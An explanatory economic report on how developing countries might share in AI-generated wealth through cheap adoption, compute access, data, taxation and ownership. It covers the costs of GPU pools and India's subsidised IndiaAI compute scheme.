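# How developing countries could secure a share of the wealth created by AI: compute, data payments, taxes, ownership and revenue sharing

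## Where AI income is earned and why poorer countries may miss it

People in almost every country now use artificial intelligence (AI), but most of the profit goes to companies in a few countries, above all the United States and China. Low- and middle-income countries, home to about 6.8 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, could claim a part of it by obtaining AI cheaply, securing computing power for their own researchers and firms, hosting data centres, charging for data, taxing AI sales and profits, buying shares in AI companies, or agreeing with richer states on how to divide the proceeds. Much of the debate concerns the "AI windfall", meaning unusually large income from AI beyond what is needed to pay for the labour and capital that go into it. What a country can collect depends on where that income is earned and who holds it.

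### The AI supply chain

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) follows a single question along the AI supply chain. A maize farmer in Brazil photographs a diseased plant and asks a chatbot on her phone what to do. The chatbot is an application, and its developers may work in India. It relies on a model, the trained program that produces the answer, which an American company may have built with data from every country that grows maize. The model runs in a data centre, quite possibly abroad, and the farmer's question travels there by undersea cable. The data centre's specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), provide the processing power, which is called "compute". American firms probably designed the chips, and a Taiwanese firm made them on Dutch machines from minerals that may have come from China. Gambacorta and Shreeti, in *The AI supply chain*, count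 training data as a separate layer, which gives five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, models and applications.

A few companies lead the AI supply chain, and *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) found the largest of them in only five economies: the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The World Bank, using the paper's data, names seventeen leading listed firms. Eleven have their headquarters in the United States, and two, Alibaba and Tencent, are Chinese. The other four specialise in narrow parts of the chain where rivals find it very hard to compete. ASML in the Netherlands, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and charges at least $220 million for each. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) identified a wider group of 1,246 firms that produce AI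 goods or services across 32 economies, with China and the United States again the biggest.

The World Bank projects that five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) will together spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which is more than Argentina's annual economic output of about $680 billion. The chip designer Nvidia is the clearest example of the profits. For the three months to 25 October 2026, it announced revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice the figure of a year earlier, with $107.6 billion coming from data centres. Its net income was $65.3 billion and its gross margin was 74.8%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That margin means about 75 cents of every dollar of sales remained after the direct cost of the products.

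Newcomers struggle because most of the cost comes before the first sale. The hardware for Colossus, a supercomputer owned by the American company xAI, had cost an estimated $7 billion or more by mid-2025, and the hardware cost of leading machines has been growing 1.9-fold each year. Once a model exists, serving another customer adds little cost, so the firm with the most customers can spread its spending most widely. That firm also learns from how its customers use the model. Skilled workers then gather where the firms are, and investors follow them.

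Developing countries supply at least a third of world exports of the goods that go into AI, according to the World Bank. China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand are the largest exporters among them. But most of the value still goes to a small number of firms.

### Rent, and what users gain

Economists define "rent" as income above the minimum the recipient would have accepted. It usually comes from scarcity or market power. Suppose a clinic pays $100 a month for an AI service that saves it $400 of staff time, and the seller would have kept supplying it for $40. The seller's rent is $60. The clinic gains $300, which does not appear in any company's accounts.

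The split between the seller and the clinic can change. If a rival appears and the price drops to $40, the whole rent passes to the clinic. If the seller learns exactly what the service is worth to each customer, it can charge the clinic $390 and keep nearly all of the gain. Recent price changes look more like the first case, at least for a fixed level of quality. Between late 2022 and late 2024, the price of processing a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) with a model as good as the original ChatGPT fell from about $20 to $0.07. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, suspect that AI companies are deliberately charging little for now in order to grow quickly. If so, users may not keep all of their present gain.

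A government that wants revenue has good reason to tax rent, because a tax on ordinary income may discourage the work or investment behind it. A tax that takes part of the clinic supplier's $60 still leaves the supplier willing to sell. But rent is hard to identify. Nvidia's margin has to cover years of research, and companies that spend $750 billion in a year expect to earn back more than the cost of their electricity. Some of what looks like rent once a product has succeeded is the reward that persuaded investors to take the risk, and taxing it heavily could discourage the next investment.

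### How AI could make poorer countries poorer

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI could leave entire countries worse off in absolute terms while the world as a whole grows richer. Their argument depends on the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports divided by the price of its imports. If the price of garments halves while the price of wheat stays the same, a country that sells garments and buys wheat must export twice as many garments to buy the same amount of wheat. A government can tax the winners within its own country to compensate the losers, but nobody has the authority to do this across borders, and few governments want to.

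Labour-saving technology is one possible cause of such a loss. In the economists' model, the developing country owns no capital. It exports goods made with simple labour, which rich countries combine with machines. World output is Y = K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of world income that capital owners receive. AI that lets machines take over some tasks raises α. This increases output, because plentiful machines now do work that scarcer people did before, and the extra output raises wages. But labour also receives a smaller share of that output, which lowers wages.

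The second effect is larger whenever the ratio of capital to labour, K/L, is below e^(1/(1−α)), which is about 4.5 in the model's units if α is one third. Firms profit from adopting the technology once the ratio passes 1, so between 1 and 4.5 they adopt it, the world gets richer and the labour-exporting country gets poorer. At a ratio of 2, for example, raising α by one percentage point increases world output by about 0.7% and reduces total labour income by about 0.8%.

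In the long run, higher returns lead investors to build up more capital, which raises wages again. In a model with only capital and labour, workers end up better off, provided the long-run interest rate is unchanged. But if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, its owners may absorb the gains, and wages can stay lower permanently. Korinek and Stiglitz do not claim to know which case will hold, but they think even a 10% chance of large labour-saving change would be reason enough to prepare.

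Early evidence on how AI affects exported services is mixed. One large online freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, according to the World Bank, which also cites studies that found outsourcing rose or did not change. In South Asia, AI that generates text and code has cut monthly job listings by about 20% in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace. Few people hold such jobs, but the jobs contribute disproportionately to growth. In Kenya, computing, professional and financial services supplied only 2% of jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19% of growth.

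Technology that saves natural resources can hurt countries that export them, just as labour-saving technology can hurt countries that rely on labour. If AI helps the world burn less fuel, an oil exporter that imports its food could be in serious difficulty. Korinek and Stiglitz expected AI to lower demand for energy and raw materials on balance, although they noted how much electricity data centres consume. This part of their argument now looks weaker, because the International Energy Agency estimates that electricity use by AI-related data centres grew 17% in 2025. Exporters of electricity or of the metals used in chips may therefore gain for some years, even if oil exporters do not.

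Markets where one winner takes nearly everything are the remaining danger, and they affect the windfall most directly. A program costs almost nothing to copy, so one firm can serve the world, and its home country may collect rents from all the others. Korinek and Stiglitz call such winners "superstar countries". They add that poorer countries used to catch up partly by using research that rich governments funded and published, and that private ownership of AI knowledge could close this path. Freely downloadable models partly address that worry, as long as companies keep releasing them. Korinek and Stiglitz see no evidence that selling data would earn the money back.

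Growiec and colleagues express the income of a country behind the technological frontier, before taxes and transfers, as its wages, plus (1 − ζ_K) times the income from capital used there, plus (1 − ζ_AI) times the income from AI used there, where each ζ is the fraction that foreigners own. If foreigners own 95% of the AI, five cents of each dollar of AI income stay in the country. As AI takes over more of the work, income shifts from wages, which stay in the country, to capital and AI income, which largely go abroad. They remark that, for people in such a country, it makes no difference whether foreigners or an autonomous AI take the gains.

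### Jobs at risk and jobs helped

The World Bank's estimates of AI's effects on jobs look much more favourable to developing countries. In August 2026, the World Bank (2026) estimated that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, puts 4.5% of existing jobs at risk of automation in developing economies and 14.2% in high-income ones. It expects AI to raise productivity meaningfully in a further 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7% in high-income ones. AI could therefore help about 3.6 jobs for every one at risk in developing economies, compared with 1.3 in high-income ones.

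Researchers produce such figures by breaking each occupation into tasks, asking human experts or an AI model how far AI could perform each one, and combining the scores. One widely used index covers 3,123 tasks in 436 occupations. The scores describe what is technically feasible in jobs as they now exist, and don't account for whether employers will adopt AI or how prices will change. A seamstress whose job no chatbot can do still loses if robots elsewhere make shirts more cheaply, because her country then earns less for each shirt. The 4.5% is therefore not evidence against Korinek and Stiglitz's concern, which was about the world price of labour.

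The 16.2% also overstates the likely benefit, since AI can help only people who use it. By April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, against 0.7% in low-income countries. That ratio is about 36 to one, while the ratio for the share of jobs AI could affect is only about three to one. To narrow the adoption gap, the World Bank advises developing countries to adopt existing tools and adapt them to local needs. At current adoption rates and with the present mix of jobs, it expects productivity to rise more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones. The risk to developing countries is low now but may rise. In the Bank's more radical scenario, AI spreads to manual work and over half of all jobs in low- and middle-income countries are exposed to it by 2035.

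### Five positions and two example countries

A country can get a share of AI income in five ways. As a user, it gains whenever AI is worth more to its people than they pay for it. As a market, it can tax what foreign companies earn from its residents. As a supplier, it can charge the AI industry for data, power or minerals. As a shareholder, it receives dividends and gains from any rise in share prices, wherever the customers live. As a member of an international arrangement, it could receive part of the profits under an agreed formula without having bought or sold anything.

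To make the yields comparable, this report uses two invented countries, Country L (low-income) and Country M (lower-middle-income). It considers a small and a large AI industry, in which final customers spend $500 billion and $10 trillion a year respectively. It assumes a 30% profit margin in both cases, which gives yearly profits of $150 billion and $3 trillion. World population is 8.2 billion and world output is $120 trillion, of which AI sales would equal about 0.4% in the small case and 8% in the large one.

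| | Country L | Country M |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 30 million | 100 million |
| GDP | $30 billion | $400 billion |
| GDP per person | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Share of world population | 0.37% | 1.2% |
| Share of world output | 0.025% | 0.33% |
| Spending on foreign AI, small case | $30 million (0.1% of GDP) | $1 billion (0.25% of GDP) |
| Spending on foreign AI, large case | $1.5 billion (5% of GDP) | $20 billion (5% of GDP) |
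| Profit on that spending, small case | $9 million | $300 million |
| Profit on that spending, large case | $450 million | $6 billion |

All these numbers are assumptions for comparison, not forecasts. The small case is cautious by the standards of late 2026, since Nvidia's profit in a single quarter is more than two fifths of what the whole industry would earn in a year in that case. Nvidia can earn this much because its customers buy chips out of investment budgets, before making the sales they hope for. The large case would make AI one of the world's largest industries.

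How profits are divided among countries will matter as much as the size of the industry. Country L has 0.37% of the world's people, but in the small case its residents provide 0.006% of the industry's revenue. Dividing profits by population would therefore give it about sixty times as much as dividing them by where customers live. Country M would get about six times as much.

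## What users gain from cheap AI

The simplest way for a poorer country to gain from AI is to use it. A nurse who gets a second opinion on an X-ray benefits whether or not her country owns AI shares or taxes AI companies. If inventors keep only a small share of the value of their inventions, most of the gain from AI should go to the people who use it, and poorer countries would not need a share of anyone's profits.

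### How much innovators keep

The best-known estimate comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who concluded in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total value their innovations created, and that nearly all the rest reached consumers. His method assumes that an innovation makes something cheaper to produce. If the innovator can keep rivals out completely, the price stays the same and the whole saving becomes profit. If rivals copy the idea at once, the price falls by the whole saving and profit does not change. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits in American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001 to find where between these extremes the economy lay. He found that innovators kept about 7% of the saving at first, and that this extra profit then faded by about 20% a year.

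As a simplified example, suppose an innovation saves society $100 a year forever, and people discount future money at 9% a year. The saving is worth 100 / 0.09, or about $1,111, today. The innovator's profit starts at $7 a year and shrinks by 20% a year, so it is worth 7 / (0.09 + 0.20), or about $24, which is 2.2% of the value of the saving.

The figure may not apply to AI. It averages half a century of improvements of every kind, including better factory routines that nobody could patent or hide. AI companies probably start with a larger share of the gains. Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% suggests this, although a margin compares profit with the price, not with what the buyer gains. But AI companies' lead fades much faster. The price of ChatGPT-level output fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens in two years, or about 94% a year. The companies also regain a lead by releasing a better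 model every few months, so their share depends on how much more buyers will pay for the newest model than for last year's.

The innovators' share is still a guess for AI, so the table below uses three values for Country L and Country M. It counts all the profit that AI companies earn in each country as the innovators' share. Part of that profit is an ordinary return on capital, so the figures are somewhat too high.

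| Share of the value that sellers keep | Users' yearly gain, Country L, small case | Country M, small case | Country L, large case | Country M, large case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | $400 million (1.3% of GDP) | $13 billion (3.3%) | $20 billion (67%) | $267 billion (67%) |
| 10% | $81 million (0.3%) | $2.7 billion (0.7%) | $4.1 billion (14%) | $54 billion (14%) |
| 50% | $9 million (0.03%) | $300 million (0.08%) | $450 million (1.5%) | $6 billion (1.5%) |

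In the large case, Nordhaus's 2.2% would mean that users gain two thirds of GDP every year from spending 5% of it. That is hard to believe unless AI has transformed the whole economy, so sellers in an industry that large would probably keep more than 2.2%. The small-case figures in the top row are easier to accept, but even there the figure for Country L falls to $9 million if sellers keep half.

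### What sets the price

Competition among model makers has been strong. Between 2018 and 2024, according to the World Bank, at least 94 companies developed more than 250 foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build applications, and the top-performing models have changed places in the rankings several times since early 2025. Running costs limit how far prices can fall, but those costs are low. At $0.07 per million tokens, a dollar buys about 14,000 short exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, compared with 50 at the late-2022 price. However, the lowest prices are for older models, and a tool that works through a long task on its own uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question.

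More than half of those foundation models came with some form of open licence. Many are open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, Kimi, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once a company publishes the weights, any hosting firm can sell access to the model. Hosts don't have to recover the cost of training, so they compete mainly on the cost of chips and electricity. A ministry that downloads a model can also keep it, and the developer cannot later raise the price or withdraw the copy.

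Developers can stop publishing new open-weight models. The World Bank found that the open share of newly released "notable" models has declined steadily since 2020. Open-weight models also need computing power to run, so a country without access to chips or a cloud service gains little from downloading one.

Sellers can make more money by charging less in poorer countries. A plan at $20 a month costs $240 a year, nearly a quarter of the average income in Country L. Suppose 10,000 people there would pay $20 a month, 200,000 would pay $4, and each user costs the company $2 a month to serve. The company would earn a monthly profit of $180,000 at the higher price and $400,000 at the lower one. Charging $4 is therefore better for the company, as long as customers in rich countries cannot buy at that price too.

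India has seen the most aggressive offers. In August 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go there at 399 rupees a month, about a fifth of the price of its standard paid plan, and that November it began offering Indian users a free year. The AI search company Perplexity gave a year of its paid service to customers of the phone company Airtel, and Google gave 18 months of its own paid AI service to customers of Airtel's rival Jio. Such discounts are worthwhile in India because it has hundreds of millions of internet users, but they may not be in Country L, which has 30 million people.

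AI companies still pay for the chips and electricity that their free plans use. In return, they get customers they may later charge and data on how people use the product. The World Bank believes global AI companies get more value from this data than the users do.

### Who uses it

People gain from cheap AI only if they use it, and in April 2025 use was far lower in developing countries than in rich ones. ChatGPT had reached 25% of internet users in high-income countries, 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. If a third of Country L's people are online, 0.7% of them is 70,000 people. Use has surely grown since then. More than half the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025 lived in developing countries, but those countries have more than four fifths of the world's people.

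The gap in AI use looks smaller among businesses. In the World Bank's survey of firms with 5 to 19 workers, about a fifth of those in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. None of the six is a low-income country, and the survey excluded informal firms and those with fewer than five workers. More than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed.

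Price explains only part of the gap. Firms in the survey's developing countries said they did not use AI, or did not use more of it, mainly because they lacked information and money. The obstacles are more basic in sub-Saharan Africa, where 32% of rural schools had no regular electricity in 2024 and 68% had no consistent internet access. Across the region, 89% of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text.

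These gaps affect growth. The World Bank attributes about two thirds of the expected difference in productivity gains between advanced and developing economies to wider AI adoption in advanced ones. In the most optimistic scenario it cites for the 2020s, AI adds 2.4 percentage points to yearly potential growth in advanced economies and 0.8 points in developing ones. Developing economies would still grow faster, at 4.9% a year against 3.6%, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 points to 1.3, so they would catch up more slowly.

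### Adopt, adapt, then advance

In 2026 the World Bank advised countries to first adopt existing AI tools, then adapt them to local conditions, and only later, if they have the means, advance to building frontier models, the most capable of their day. In its *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the work, warned that countries have little time to get this right.

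The Bank expects the largest benefits from adapting AI tools to local conditions, because imported tools often fail. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. A British model for sorting patients with suspected COVID-19 performed much worse on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. A screening tool for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images that nurses took, because the lighting in clinics differed from that in the model's training images. Developers can fix some of these problems cheaply by connecting a chatbot to local documents or by building on an open model, as the makers of SEA-LION did for South-East Asian languages.

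One of the World Bank's main examples is Rori, a maths tutor in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones and weak networks. Henkel and colleagues (2024) studied about 1,000 pupils in eleven schools, some of which gave their pupils two 30-minute sessions a week for eight months. Those pupils improved by 0.37 standard deviations more than the others, which the Bank equates to nearly a full year of learning, at about $5 per student. But the sessions added roughly 30 hours of maths to ordinary lessons, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tutor and how much from extra practice. The number of schools was also small. At $5 each, 6 million pupils in Country L would cost $30 million a year, as much as the country spends on all foreign AI in the small case.

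In a stronger test in the Indian state of Telangana, Burlig and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 250 villages to receive forecasts of the monsoon's arrival well in advance, an offer of crop insurance, or neither. Farmers who learned that the rains would be better than they had expected spent up to a third more on their farms, while those who got bad news planted less land. The World Bank reports net savings of up to $560 per farmer, more than half of a year's average income in Country L, though this is not a typical result.

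A forecast helps farmers only if they can act on it. Earlier programmes that sent advisers to farmers often improved their knowledge but did not reliably raise yields or profits, because the farmers lacked credit for seed and fertiliser or a buyer for a larger harvest. Similarly, an AI assistant on WhatsApp for small businesses in Kenya helped only those already doing well.

According to the World Bank, the gains that governments can already see in public services come largely from predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies. Developers can often build such systems on a laptop with local data, so these gains depend little on what the leading AI companies charge and are poor evidence for the value of those companies' newest models. In health care, only 0.2% of articles on AI measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

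### Keeping the freedom to switch

Low prices may not last once customers depend on a supplier. Growiec and colleagues suspect that AI companies are charging little now to grow. How much they could raise prices later depends on what it costs customers to switch. The clinic from the earlier example pays $100 a month for an AI service that a rival would supply for $40. If moving its records and retraining its staff would cost $1,200, switching would save the clinic money in the first year only if its current supplier charged more than $140 a month. If the records were in a format that any supplier could read, and switching cost only $300, that threshold would drop to $65.

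The World Bank therefore advises countries to make sure their national systems work with several platforms and providers. It also suggests buying from suppliers in different countries, partly because governments can restrict access for political reasons, as the United States has done with advanced chips since 2018. But products from different countries may not work well together and may come with conflicting rules.

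Self-sufficiency would be much more expensive, and the Bank doubts that it would work. A country with its own data centre still has to import the chips. If every country builds its own system, they all lose the savings that come from serving a world market. The Bank prefers to combine open models with computing centres that neighbouring countries share.

### What governments can afford

David Grigorian's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Center for Global Development, November 2026) made the fiscal case for this approach. Public debt is already high in much of the developing world, and governments often measure the full budget cost of subsidies and other support for an AI industry poorly. Grigorian sees adopting AI as the opportunity within reach, through better governance and conditions that let businesses use it productively. Bove (2026), in *Before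 AI gains materialize*, reported a similar worry from the credit rating agency Moody's, that governments face the spending and the debt risk before the benefits arrive.

Country L has little public money to spare for AI. Wages and debt service take up to 80% of public spending in many developing economies, according to *Two speed AI*, a March 2026 commentary in the newspaper DT Next. If Country L's government spends $6 billion (20% of GDP) and 80% of that goes to wages and debt service, it has $1.2 billion left, or $40 per person. The hardware alone for xAI's Colossus cost more than the government's entire budget. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the race to build the biggest model a fool's errand for such countries, according to Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority*.

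Adopting AI also requires reliable electricity, broadband and schools that teach children to read, which cost far more than chatbot subscriptions and take years to build. But unlike a half-finished data centre, they would be useful even if AI brings smaller gains than expected.

### Lost exports

Cheap AI does not make up for lost export jobs. Suppose Country M's call centres employ 200,000 people and earn $1 billion a year from foreign clients, and AI takes 30% of the business. The country loses $300 million a year in foreign currency, as much as its users gain in the small case if sellers keep half the value. The gains and losses also fall on different people. Some of the users' gains are saved time and better advice, which cannot pay for imported wheat or fuel.

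Exporters who adopt AI may not keep the benefit. If every garment factory in the world uses it to cut costs by 10%, competition will pass most of the saving to the people who buy the clothes, many of them in rich countries. Nordhaus's finding that producers keep little of the gain applies here too, but in this case the producers are in poorer countries.

Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, takes the objection further. Proenca assumes, without predicting it, that AI transforms the economy and that robots come to drive growth. In that scenario, exporting becomes harder, and poor countries get a relatively small boost from the first wave of AI, which does mental work. Proenca proposes helping local firms acquire AI-equipped machines, since whoever owns the robots gets rich. This is also a form of adoption, but it requires much more capital than a cheap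 subscription, and poorer countries lack capital.

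## Access to computing power

People cannot use open-weight models without the compute to run them, as Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, and training one in a language such as Hausa or Khmer takes still more. How much compute a country needs depends on the task. Training a large model from scratch can take thousands of GPUs for months. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with local data, may take a handful of GPUs for a few days. Inference, or answering users' questions, requires compute for as long as people use the model.

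A government can provide computing power through a subsidised national pool, a centre shared with other countries, vouchers for foreign cloud services, or capacity that companies donate or set aside.

### Where the machines are

Only 32 countries host data centres specialised for AI, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026). Africa and Latin America together have 3% of the world's AI compute but more than a quarter of its people. The gap will probably grow for some years, because the United States had about three quarters of the data centre capacity under construction in September 2025.

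Counting data centres understates the gap in computing power, since many of them store files and run websites and contain few GPUs. Brazil has 1% of the world's data centres but only 0.2% of its computing power, according to a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*. The United Nations Development Programme's *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* draws on data about 11,000 data scientists in Zindi, the largest network of AI talent in Africa. Of these, 1% had GPUs at their workplace and another 4% could pay for access. The other 95% lacked adequate computing power for research.

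Calls for more GPUs rarely include a number. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* reports one panel speaker's estimate. Dr Gitau put Africa's need at 2.5 million GPU-hours a year (a GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour). About 360 GPUs in use 80% of the time would meet that need, and they would cost about $14 million at $40,000 each. The estimate probably reflects what today's researchers and developers could use, so it would rise as more people gained access and skills. The amount is still very small compared with the plans that governments announce.

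### What a GPU-hour costs

The cost of owning a GPU for an hour is its yearly capital cost, divided by the hours it actually works, plus electricity. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so:

cost per GPU-hour = yearly capital cost / (8,760 × utilisation) + power

The yearly capital cost works like a mortgage payment, which covers both interest and repayment. For a price P, a cost of capital r and a life of n years, it is P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). A GPU that costs $40,000 with its share of the building, network and cooling, and lasts four years, costs about $14,000 a year at 15% and $12,100 at 8%. Before power, that gives:

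| Share of the time the GPU is busy | Cost per hour at 15% | Cost per hour at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2.00 | $1.72 |
| 50% | $3.20 | $2.76 |
| 20% | $8.00 | $6.89 |

Poorer countries pay more to borrow, and their governments often ask lenders for cheaper finance. But cutting the cost of capital from 15% to 8% saves only 28 cents an hour on a GPU that is in use 80% of the time, while letting use fall to 20% adds $6 an hour. Electricity prices also matter less than idle time. If each GPU, with its cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, power adds 14 cents an hour at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour and 42 cents at $0.30. Power cuts would do more damage than high electricity prices, because they leave GPUs idle.

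Countries can rent GPUs instead of buying them. In January 2025 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put the world market price at $2.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. At $3, owning is cheaper than renting only if the machines are busy more than 56% of the time, assuming the owner pays 15% for capital and $0.10 for power. At $2.50, they must be busy more than 68% of the time.

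The $40,000 figure is a mid-range assumption. BasisPoint Insight's *What the Union Budget 2026 Can—and Should Not—Do for AI* gives $25,000 to $40,000 for the GPU alone, before power, cooling, land and networking. The newest generation costs more. The Indian provider Yotta is buying 95,000 Nvidia GPUs, including 50,000 of the new Vera Rubin type, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race* (2026) puts the investment at $7.5 billion, or about $79,000 per GPU. An hour on such a machine costs roughly twice as much, though it also does more work in that time.

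### India's subsidised pool

The IndiaAI Mission is the most developed attempt by a lower-middle-income country to give its people cheap compute. India's cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years. That is about $1.2 billion at the early-2025 rate of 86 rupees to the dollar, which the conversions below also use. Over 40% of the budget is for compute, and the rest is for datasets, models, training and other work.

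Private companies, not the government, buy and install most of the GPUs, and bid the hourly price at which they will rent them out. Ten companies won places in the first round, offering 18,693 GPUs, of which 12,896 were Nvidia H100s, a type widely used for training large models. Four more joined in the second round, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The companies include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. After three rounds, the average lowest bid was about 115 rupees ($1.34) per GPU-hour, and about 140 rupees ($1.63) for an H100.

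Users pay less than that because the state covers 40% of the bill for most work and 100% for building foundation models, as Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported in 2025. On average, users pay about 65 rupees ($0.76) an hour. Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission* gives 92 rupees ($1.07) for an H100.

By March 2026 providers had brought 38,231 GPUs into the pool, nearly four times the original target of 10,000, but installation can lag well behind. In June 2025 they had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs approved by then, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. In February 2026 Vaishnaw promised another 20,000 "in the coming weeks", according to PIB's *India’s AI Moment* (2026), a government publication. In November Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with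 Affordable Compute and Startup Support* (2026), on the government's own website, still gave the total as more than 38,000.

Start-ups, small firms, researchers, universities and government bodies apply for GPU time through an online portal. Officials look at eligibility, the hours requested and the subsidy needed, and review large requests more closely. *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026) breaks down the projects approved by March. Government bodies had the most, with 78, followed by established start-ups and small firms with 46, early-stage start-ups with 30, academics and researchers with 27, students with five and early-stage researchers with four.

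People who work with the scheme disagree about who should get GPUs first. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads the research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, warned in an interview for *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) that first come, first served favours institutions that are already good at writing proposals. He would give researchers working on Indian languages and safety a basic allocation with little paperwork. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY would concentrate the GPUs on a few strong teams, because scale matters so much for the largest models. Balaji's approach suits a country that wants one competitive model, while something closer to Subbarao's suits a country that wants hundreds of people to learn to build models.

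Users also complained to Singh about reliability. A lease lasts at most seven days, which is a risk for fine-tuning runs that take longer. Start-ups promise their customers fixed prices for long periods and cannot easily absorb a sudden rise in compute costs. Subbarao mentioned past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, an Indian supercomputer for AI, and said that many of the pool's GPUs are better suited to inference than to training the largest models.

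People use little of India's GPU pool. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours by August 2026. That is less than 3% of the 335 million hours that 38,231 GPUs would supply if they ran all year. The government separately lists the 20 foundation-model proposals it supports, which take far more. *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, found that over 85% of some $128 million in compute subsidies had gone to Indian generative models. At the H100 price, that would buy about 67 million GPU-hours, which is still only a fifth of one year's capacity.

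A senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." This hurts the providers, whose bids are below the cost of $1.72 an hour before power in the table above, which assumes cheap finance and machines busy 80% of the time. They must have bought their chips for less than $40,000, expected them to last longer than four years, or counted on selling the remaining hours to customers who pay more. The government now plans to encourage them to sell spare hours to anyone in the world at commercial rates.

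It has also changed the terms of its newest round, for 10,000 more GPUs. The state will buy five years of GPU time from the winners and allocate it to applicants as they come. If it pays the earlier average price for every hour, that would cost about $590 million, half of the mission's budget. Taxpayers, rather than the companies, would then bear the cost of any hour that nobody wants.

So far the mission has spent little. In its first year, 2024–25, it spent 192 million rupees ($2.2 million). The government cut the 2025–26 budget from 20 billion rupees to 8 billion, and the mission had spent only about 2.57 billion ($30 million) when Business Standard (2026) reported. These sums are much smaller than the $128 million in subsidies that Takshashila counted as disbursed, so the government had probably committed most of that money but not yet paid it.

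Countries can also buy their own machines. Uzbekistan plans to spend $200 million on government data centres with Nvidia GPUs, according to Digital Watch's *Regional Leaders Discuss AI-Ready Digital Infrastructure*. At $40,000 per GPU, that would buy 5,000 of them. If they ran 80% of the time, they would supply about 35 million GPU-hours a year, fourteen times Gitau's estimate for all of Africa. A small country will have more trouble finding enough useful work for that many GPUs than buying them.

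If Country L had as many GPUs per person as India's pool, it would have about 790. Installing them would cost $32 million. At a 15% cost of capital, the yearly cost would be $11 million before power, which is over a third of what Country L's people spend on all foreign AI in the small case. If the GPUs were in use 20% of the time, they would supply only 1.4 million GPU-hours a year. On the same per-person basis, Country M would have about 2,600 GPUs, costing $37 million a year.

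### Sharing a centre

Neighbouring countries can keep GPUs busier by sharing them. Suppose ten small countries each have enough work for 100 GPUs, but only a fifth of the time. If each buys its own, they will have 1,000 GPUs that are idle 80% of the time and cost $8 per GPU for each hour of use. If their busy periods fall at random, five or more countries will need GPUs at once only about 3% of the time, so a shared centre with 400 GPUs could serve all ten with little waiting. Its GPUs would be busy half the time, which would lower the hourly cost to $3.20, and the centre would need $16 million of capital instead of $40 million.

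The saving is smaller if everyone has the same deadlines. A single country could also buy 25 GPUs and let each job run four times as long. That works for many fine-tuning jobs but not for large training runs, which need many GPUs at the same time.

South Africa's publicly owned Centre for High Performance Computing already gives researchers and institutions across the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, access to its computers. Brookings presents it as an example for other regions. The centre allocates computing power to researchers, whereas IndiaAI relies on privately owned machines priced by the hour. This suits universities better than start-ups, which want to run a product every day and need to know what it will cost.

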